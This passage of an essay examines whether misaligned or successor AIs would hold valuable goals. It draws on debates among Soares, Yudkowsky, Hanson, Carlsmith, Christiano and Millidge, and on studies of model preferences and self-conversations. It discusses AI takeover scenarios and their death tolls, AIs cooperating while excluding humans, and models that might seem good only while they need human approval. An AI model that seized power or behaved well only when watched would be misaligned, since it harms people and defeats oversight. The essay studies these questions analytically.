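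The queen is conscious and her people are intelligent enough to cross space, but neither trait has made them kind. Anyone who expects an advanced mind to respect other minds has to explain what would cause it to.

The other parable, which Soares and Yudkowsky reprint in the supplement to their book, is about complexity. An engineer doubts that an AI's values will be simple, and finds this reassuring because he values complexity. The AI then burns everyone for fuel, takes the stars apart and builds galaxies of puppet shows, which satisfy drives it picked up in training. No two puppets ever say the same words. But nobody is watching, and the AI, which never had feelings, had itself dismantled long ago to make room for more shows.

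Before the disaster, another engineer remarks that humans might seem just as single-minded to a machine that wanted titanium cubes. We would fill galaxy after galaxy with happy civilisations and never use even one galaxy for cubes. The differences between those civilisations would matter to us, but not to the machine.

Soares prefers vanilla ice cream to chocolate, but doesn't mind which an AI prefers. He does want AIs to share his wider desire that everyone should have ice cream they enjoy, and that aliens should get whatever satisfies them. Not everyone necessarily has this desire, even though it is about everyone. He thinks critics often mistake his wish to give AIs this desire for a wish to make them like vanilla.

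By his own account, he was stating his position and not arguing for it at length. Christiano replied that Hanson and Sutton would not recognise themselves in the parables, which seems right. Neither of them needs to believe that every advanced mind loves other minds. Hanson expects AIs to inherit particular values from human culture, and the argument from fairness concerns what we owe to AIs with different values. The parables work best against people who think that intelligence or complexity will be enough. (Christiano also suspects that AIs might care slightly about weaker creatures, as humans do.)

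### Four possible stewards

Soares had compared possible futures in more detail in a 2022 essay written with Rob Bensinger's help. His best case was a future run by humans with a superintelligence that pursues what they would ideally want. Next came humans without superintelligence, then a typical alien species, and finally a misaligned AI, whose goals differ from what people would ideally want. He guessed that value falls by a large factor at each step.

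Soares did not want humans to run everything unaided. If humans never built superintelligence, he gave odds of four to one that aliens, or AIs built by aliens, would eventually overpower them. His rounded odds for that scenario imply a 3 per cent chance of the best class of outcome and about a 42 per cent chance of a mediocre universe with nobody conscious in it. He would also be glad to meet aliens, even though humans would then control fewer stars.

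As a cosmopolitan, Soares would still act on his own compassion rather than on an average of everyone's wishes. If the ant-people were about to destroy a weaker species they didn't care about, he would try to protect it, by trade if possible.

He ranks aliens above misaligned AIs because they evolved by a process more like ours, so he expects their values to overlap more with ours and more of them to be conscious. He was 90 per cent confident that if people made hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AIs, fewer than one in a hundred would be conscious. He calls all these numbers rough, and this one depends on a partial theory of consciousness that he doesn't set out. The ranking also gives little weight to Hanson's point about culture, since the ants, unlike the AIs, never learned from human writing.

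### Waiting, and whether the argument proves too much

In the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say they want humanity to build superintelligence one day, and that a future locked into the values of present-day humans would be dystopian. They also say that killing everyone alive would be a tragedy whatever came afterwards. They object to handing over power now for a reason that resembles the paradox of tolerance, in which a society that tolerates everything may be taken over by the intolerant. A mind without cosmopolitan values could use its head start to prevent any other civilisation from arising in its part of the universe. They can imagine a diverse civilisation later creating some such minds, behind suitable guardrails, but they would never give one absolute power.

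They therefore propose to back off and find a saner approach. This partly answers the charge that they want a society of servants, because people who object to enslaving AIs can choose not to build AIs they would have to enslave. Sutton would probably reply with the first step of his argument, that nobody is in a position to make the whole world wait.

On the day the book appeared, Hanson (2025) objected in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* that its reasoning would "prove way too much". In his paraphrase, nobody can predict from a mind's training what it will want once it is powerful, and few possible minds are joyful, so future AIs will probably kill us and have little of value in their own lives. Hanson replies that culture and natural selection will change our human descendants too, and we can't predict what they will want either. If we divide all future creatures into a small "us"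 and a big "them", he argues, the same reasoning implies that we should prevent "them" from existing.

Hanson answers the objection that AIs will change faster than people by saying that culture also changes values quickly. He sees much less difference than critics do in how pliable human and AI desires are. He doubts that joy is rare and that training predicts nothing. He also doubts that all influence must come early, since people might reward and correct AIs over a long period.

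Hanson suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares regard culture as minor compared with DNA as a source of human values. If culture supplies most of our values, our descendants could drift very far from them, and AIs that learn from our culture could inherit many of them, so human and AI drift would be more alike. But if biology supplies most of our values, human drift has limits that AI drift lacks.

### Tolerance as a human value

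Carlsmith agrees with Soares that respect for strange minds may not be universal, but adds that human values include views about how to treat those who don't share them. A decent person who woke up among weak aliens with odd tastes would not kill them to make better use of their planet, because the aliens' wish to live counts for something in itself.

He separates the fear that AIs will kill people and seize their property from the fear that AIs' values will shape the future and leave it empty. To isolate the second fear, he imagines a human sect whose members are kind, always obey the law, and spend their money on paperclips. Most liberals would say that what the members keep in their garages is their own business, just as it is for stamp collectors. He then imagines that the sect prospers through honest work until it controls most of the future's resources, while everyone else keeps a very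 large backyard.

Carlsmith still thinks it would be a catastrophic waste to turn nearly all those resources into paperclips. But he compares the contest to countries racing to settle empty land. AIs that killed people would instead be invaders, and people would be justified in using force against them that they couldn't justify using against a neighbour who was winning fairly. He stresses that he isn't predicting such well-behaved AIs.

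The same reasoning applies to Yudkowsky's plan for a very advanced AI that people could trust with complicated goals. The AI would do what existing humans would want if they knew more and thought better, as far as their wishes agreed. Yudkowsky argued, partly on grounds of fairness, that the programmers should count the wishes of all humanity, not only their own. Carlsmith asks why they should not also include AIs, if AIs whose interests matter morally already exist. If the answer is that those AIs have different values and would make the future worse by our standards, the programmers could exclude many humans for the same reason. Carlsmith would not extend this tolerance to murderers, or to sadists who want private torture chambers. In 2008, Yudkowsky advised against creating AIs with moral claims of their own until people were much better prepared for them. Carlsmith agrees, but worries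 that we will need a better plan.

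## Would AIs come to value such things anyway?

Yudkowsky's argument depends on the factual claim that a mind is unlikely to end up with human values unless someone carefully gives it those values. Hanson questioned this claim in a 2009 comment on *Value is Fragile*, asking whether Yudkowsky thought the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values, or expected such values to become rare only in the stage after ours.

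Yudkowsky replied that evolution's winding path only seems like a "moral miracle" because we judge it by the values it gave us. This explains why we feel lucky, but not whether other paths might lead to similar values. He also guessed that an evolved alien species would probably have something like pleasure and pain, might well have human-like boredom, and probably wouldn't have a sense of humour. He thought a paperclip maximiser might feel pleasure and pain but was unlikely to have human-like boredom or a sense of humour. He was imagining one that grew out of self-improving code or that careless programmers had built, whereas today's AI systems learn from human writing.

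### Boredom as a means and as an end

*In Praise of Boredom* explains why Yudkowsky doubts that AIs would come to share human boredom. An animal that never tried anything new would miss better food and safer places to sleep, so evolution favoured animals that explored. Exploring began as a means to survival, but novelty is now a terminal value for people, who seek it even when it gains them nothing, much as they enjoy sex while using contraception. An efficient maximiser also needs to explore, but only while exploring helps it achieve its goal.

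Suppose an agent knows an activity worth 100 points a day. It can instead spend a day trying a new one, which is worth 60 points that day. One new activity in a hundred is worth 110 points a day from then on, and nothing is worth more. A trial therefore loses 40 points and has a 1 per cent chance of adding 10 points to every remaining day. With n days left, the expected gain is 0.01 × 10 × n = 0.1n, which is more than 40 if n is more than 400. An agent with a million days left will start exploring at once and find a 110-point activity after about 100 trials on average. It will then repeat that activity until the end, having spent about 0.01 per cent of its life exploring.

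Suppose a person in the same position gets an extra 60 points from novelty itself. This person never settles on one activity, because even a poor new one is worth 120 points on the first day, while repeating the best one is worth only 110.

One commenter objected that the agent in such examples stops exploring only because there is nothing left to find. In a large enough space of possibilities, an efficient agent would keep looking and would behave much as if it were bored. The commenter is right about this. If there were no best activity, and each successful trial added another 10 points a day, the agent would explore for about the first half of its million days, then stop because each success also raises the points it gives up on a trial day. But its goal would still determine what it looked for, and the search need not involve anyone who enjoys it. A paperclip maximiser would search for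 better ways to mine stars, and Yudkowsky expects it to search less as improvements became harder to find.

Hanson doubted that most people want the kind of novelty Yudkowsky describes. Many, he said, are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, as long as it brings them money, status and sex. If they want a new car every year, they want it as a sign of status and don't expect to learn anything from it. Yudkowsky thought these people's lives looked repetitive only from a distance, and asked whether they ate the same food every day or saw the same film every time they went to the cinema.

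His examples show that people dislike exact repetition, which is enough to make an endlessly replayed experience unattractive. But his objection to Peer carving table legs needs the stronger claim that people want to keep learning, which the examples don't show.

### Could competition produce friendship again?

In a talk in San Diego in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge considered a world where many AIs compete and none rules the rest. He argued that harsh competition produced human values, in reply to the common fear that it would eliminate every value that did not help an AI gain resources. Groups whose members cooperate beat individuals who fight one another, so evolution favoured affection and friendship. Play and curiosity help animals learn, and anger makes them punish cheats, which keeps cooperation fair. Many other mammals have similar drives.

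He also doubts that competition makes everything alike. Plankton compete for the same sunlight in a nearly uniform ocean, yet they are enormously varied. When one species becomes common, others do well by specialising against it.

Values like ours evolve only under certain conditions, however, and he thinks AIs may not meet them all.

| Condition | How AIs might differ |
|---|---|
| Agents have roughly equal power | One AI could become stronger than all the others together |
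| Both sides can gain from a deal | AIs that each want only one thing, such as paperclips or staplers, would have less to trade |
| Cheating is possible, but others can deter it | AIs might read each other's minds so well that nobody needed values that guard against cheating |
| Agents remember past dealings | AIs would probably do this better than people |
| Agents can communicate | AIs could share thoughts directly, or even merge, leaving no separate parties to cooperate |
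| Agents can't calculate every consequence, so they follow rules such as "do not steal" | AIs might work out each time whether stealing pays |

A calculating agent might cooperate for a long time without being anyone's friend. Suppose two agents each gain 3 points a round while they cooperate. If one betrays the other, it gains 5 points that round, and both gain 1 point a round afterward. Let p be the chance that each round is followed by another. Cooperating is worth 3/(1 − p) points on average and betrayal is worth 5 + p/(1 − p), so cooperating is at least as good when p is at least one half. If p drops to 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 points and betrayal about 5.7, so the agent would betray its partner.

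Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on the talk that caring about a friend for the friend's own sake is different from acting like a friend because it is useful. People often do useful things from habit, without calculating, but they drop the habit once it stops being useful. As a child, Byrnes used to ask his parents to drive him places, and he stopped when this no longer served him well. He wants real friendship to exist in the distant future, and doesn't much care whether merely useful cooperation does. Another commenter compared cooperating AIs to corporations, which have reputations and keep agreements, although a world containing only corporations would be dead.

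Millidge mostly agreed. He claimed only that competition can produce goodness, as it did in human evolution. He accepted that AIs might cooperate without including humans, and that their cooperation might not involve values we consider good.

This leaves open which kind of cooperation AIs will have. Human friendship was also useful before people valued it for its own sake, and training might lead AIs to value it that way too, as evolution led us to. That seems more likely if developers reward friendly behaviour before an AI is clever enough to work out when being friendly benefits it.

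### A trillionth of the universe

Christiano and Soares had argued about a related question in 2023, in the comments on Soares's parables. Christiano said that humans care a little about what weaker creatures want, even when those creatures can do nothing in return. He thought people would collectively spend far more than a millionth of their resources on this, while Yudkowsky and Soares seemed to him about 90 per cent sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. He asked why the two were so confident that AIs would be a million times less kind, given that humans are the only example we have of an intelligent species. Even a trillionth could be plenty, since a trillionth of 10^22 stars is ten billion stars.

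Yudkowsky considered the objection that he was shooting at a barn and then drawing a target around the bullet hole. Arguing that AIs will like art because humans do would be that kind of mistake. But any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would be kind, so humans did not pick the question to suit themselves.

Yudkowsky listed about ten accidents that helped make humans kind, such as their need to trade favours and their use of empathy to understand one another. Christiano thought a long list made kindness seem less strange, because other minds would have accidents of their own. AIs, for example, learn to imitate people who are known to be kind, and train in settings where being kind to humans works well.

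He took one counterargument more seriously. Evolution shaped people's kindness when they weren't intelligent enough to work out when being kind would benefit them, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent. But he thought this continued training would remove an AI's kindness only if being kind was a disadvantage during training.

Soares accepted that people might have an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on them in precisely the right way. But he worried that there are many ways to care about what weak creatures want, and that most of them miss what we would want. An AI might grant everyone's wishes, for example, and only the people who wished most carefully would survive. An AI that tried to satisfy a baby's preferences might or might not let the baby grow up. He suspected that humans who met a young alien species would teach the aliens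 about friendship instead of giving them what they asked for.

Christiano replied that most people would ask the aliens, and would try something else if the aliens hated the proposed help. Soares was more worried that the aliens might accept each change in a series and end up with a result they would have rejected at the start. This is the same problem as the drifting standard, except that a more powerful party chooses the steps.

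The exchange led Soares to give a little more weight to the possibility that an AI would keep people alive but alter them to suit itself, which he now put at no less than 1 in 1,000. Christiano thought an AI takeover had about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people.

Christiano's argument is more about whether people would survive than about how good the future would be. An AI that left humans ten billion stars could still waste all the others, like Carlsmith's paperclip-buying sect. Christiano did not dispute Soares's claim that AIs won't acquire cosmopolitan values by default.

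### What AIs learn from human writing

People get ideas such as justice, duty and charity largely from their culture, and have written a great deal about them. Millidge therefore expects language models to understand these values well, and thinks AIs will be easier to align with them than with the drives built into human brains.

An essay posted on LessWrong in November 2025 goes further, arguing that a future of paperclips is very unlikely. Its author points out that AI models trained on data about the same world tend to learn similar internal descriptions of it, though they could still use those descriptions to pursue almost any goal. The author also expects AIs to have a form of boredom, because language models easily get stuck repeating themselves and developers will need to build in something that breaks the loop. But this boredom might be unlike ours. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who can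 play one level of a video game forever because they count it as new whenever the pixels change shade.

The author estimates the chances that successors would meet six conditions for being worthwhile. They have an 80 per cent chance of being conscious, 90 per cent of existing as separate minds and 99 per cent of caring about each other, provided they want to have fun. They also have a 90 per cent chance of getting bored, 80 per cent of avoiding wireheading and 90 per cent of continuing to learn. Multiplying these gives about 46 per cent, which the author lowers to one-third because the list is incomplete.

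For a future with nothing of value in it, the author multiplies the six chances of failure and gets 4 in 10 million. But this is the chance that all six conditions fail. If value is as fragile as Yudkowsky thinks, one failure may be enough, and by the same figures the chance of at least one is 54 per cent. (Both sums assume that the conditions are independent, which is doubtful.)

Some evidence suggests that models pick up a human outlook from text. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B an 18-item survey on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. The first version had only learned to predict text, while Meta had trained the second further to be a helpful and harmless assistant. The first scored within the typical range of 5,171 human adults on three of the four scales, and just below it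 on "enticing". The assistant scored below that range on "good", "safe" and "alive".

Later training may remove part of what a model absorbed from human writing. But the survey covers beliefs about the world, not a model's values.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied preferences more directly in *Utility Engineering*. They had 23 language models choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one less than 1 per cent of the time.

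The more capable models also had more similar preferences, though not always attractive ones. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Consistent preferences are no sign of good ones, since a perfect paperclip maximiser would have no cycles in its preferences either.

The study also includes a small test of instrumental value. In 20 scenarios, a starting situation could lead to a better or worse outcome with various probabilities. Larger models came closer to rating the starting situations by their likely outcomes, and this pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. So the models' answers distinguish means from ends to some extent, but they are still answers to questions. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest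 models named their own highest-rated option only a little over 60 per cent of the time.

### Models left to themselves

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let pairs of copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other with instructions such as "You have complete freedom". In its 2025 report on the model, it analysed 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long. Nearly all soon turned to consciousness, then to mutual gratitude and spiritual language. Many ended in silence or emojis, and one contained 2,725 spiral emojis.

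The copies were warm and curious, but the ends of their conversations look rather like the mind without boredom that Yudkowsky describes. When Anthropic allowed the copies to stop, they did so after about seven turns, usually before the repetition began. Some of the repetition may have come from having to continue after they had run out of things to say.

Later models behaved differently. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, which summarises a repeat of the test on seven Claude models, reports blissful endings in 32 per cent of conversations for Opus 4.1 and none for version 4.5 and later. For Claude Mythos Preview, 55 per cent of conversations finished in repetitive talk about being unable to end them. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found the blissful state in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in three other companies' models, but they used longer conversations and a broader definition. In conversations between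 different models, according to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), each model often pulls the other towards its own usual ending. Because the ending depends so much on the version and the partner, it is more likely to be a habit of conversation than a terminal value.

A model's choice of tasks may reveal more about what it values. When Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4 pairs of tasks, the model rated 87 per cent of the harmful ones below doing nothing, and it slightly preferred easy tasks to hard ones. *fable and mythos model welfare* reports that by 2026 Claude Mythos 5 had the strongest preference of any model tested for difficult, creative and beneficial tasks. By the standards of Fun Theory, that would be an improvement. But a model that liked hard and useful work for its own sake would make the same choices as one that had learned that such choices earn approval.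 Their choices would differ only when approval no longer mattered, for example because the model had become too powerful to need it. None of these tests puts a model in that position, and running one that did would be dangerous.
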